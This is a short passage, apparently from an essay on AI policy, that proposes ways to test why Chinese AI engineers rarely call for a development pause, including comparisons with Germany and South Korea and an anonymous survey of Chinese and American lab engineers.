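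A country that is free but behind in AI, such as Germany or South Korea, would make a better comparison. If engineers there rarely call for a pause either, then being behind is probably enough to explain much of the silence in China. Chinese researchers working abroad would also be useful to study, since they grew up with the same memories and slogans but can sign a letter more easily, though some have families in China to think about. The most direct test would be a new anonymous survey of engineers at Chinese and American laboratories, with the same question about a reciprocal pause and no WeChat account required.
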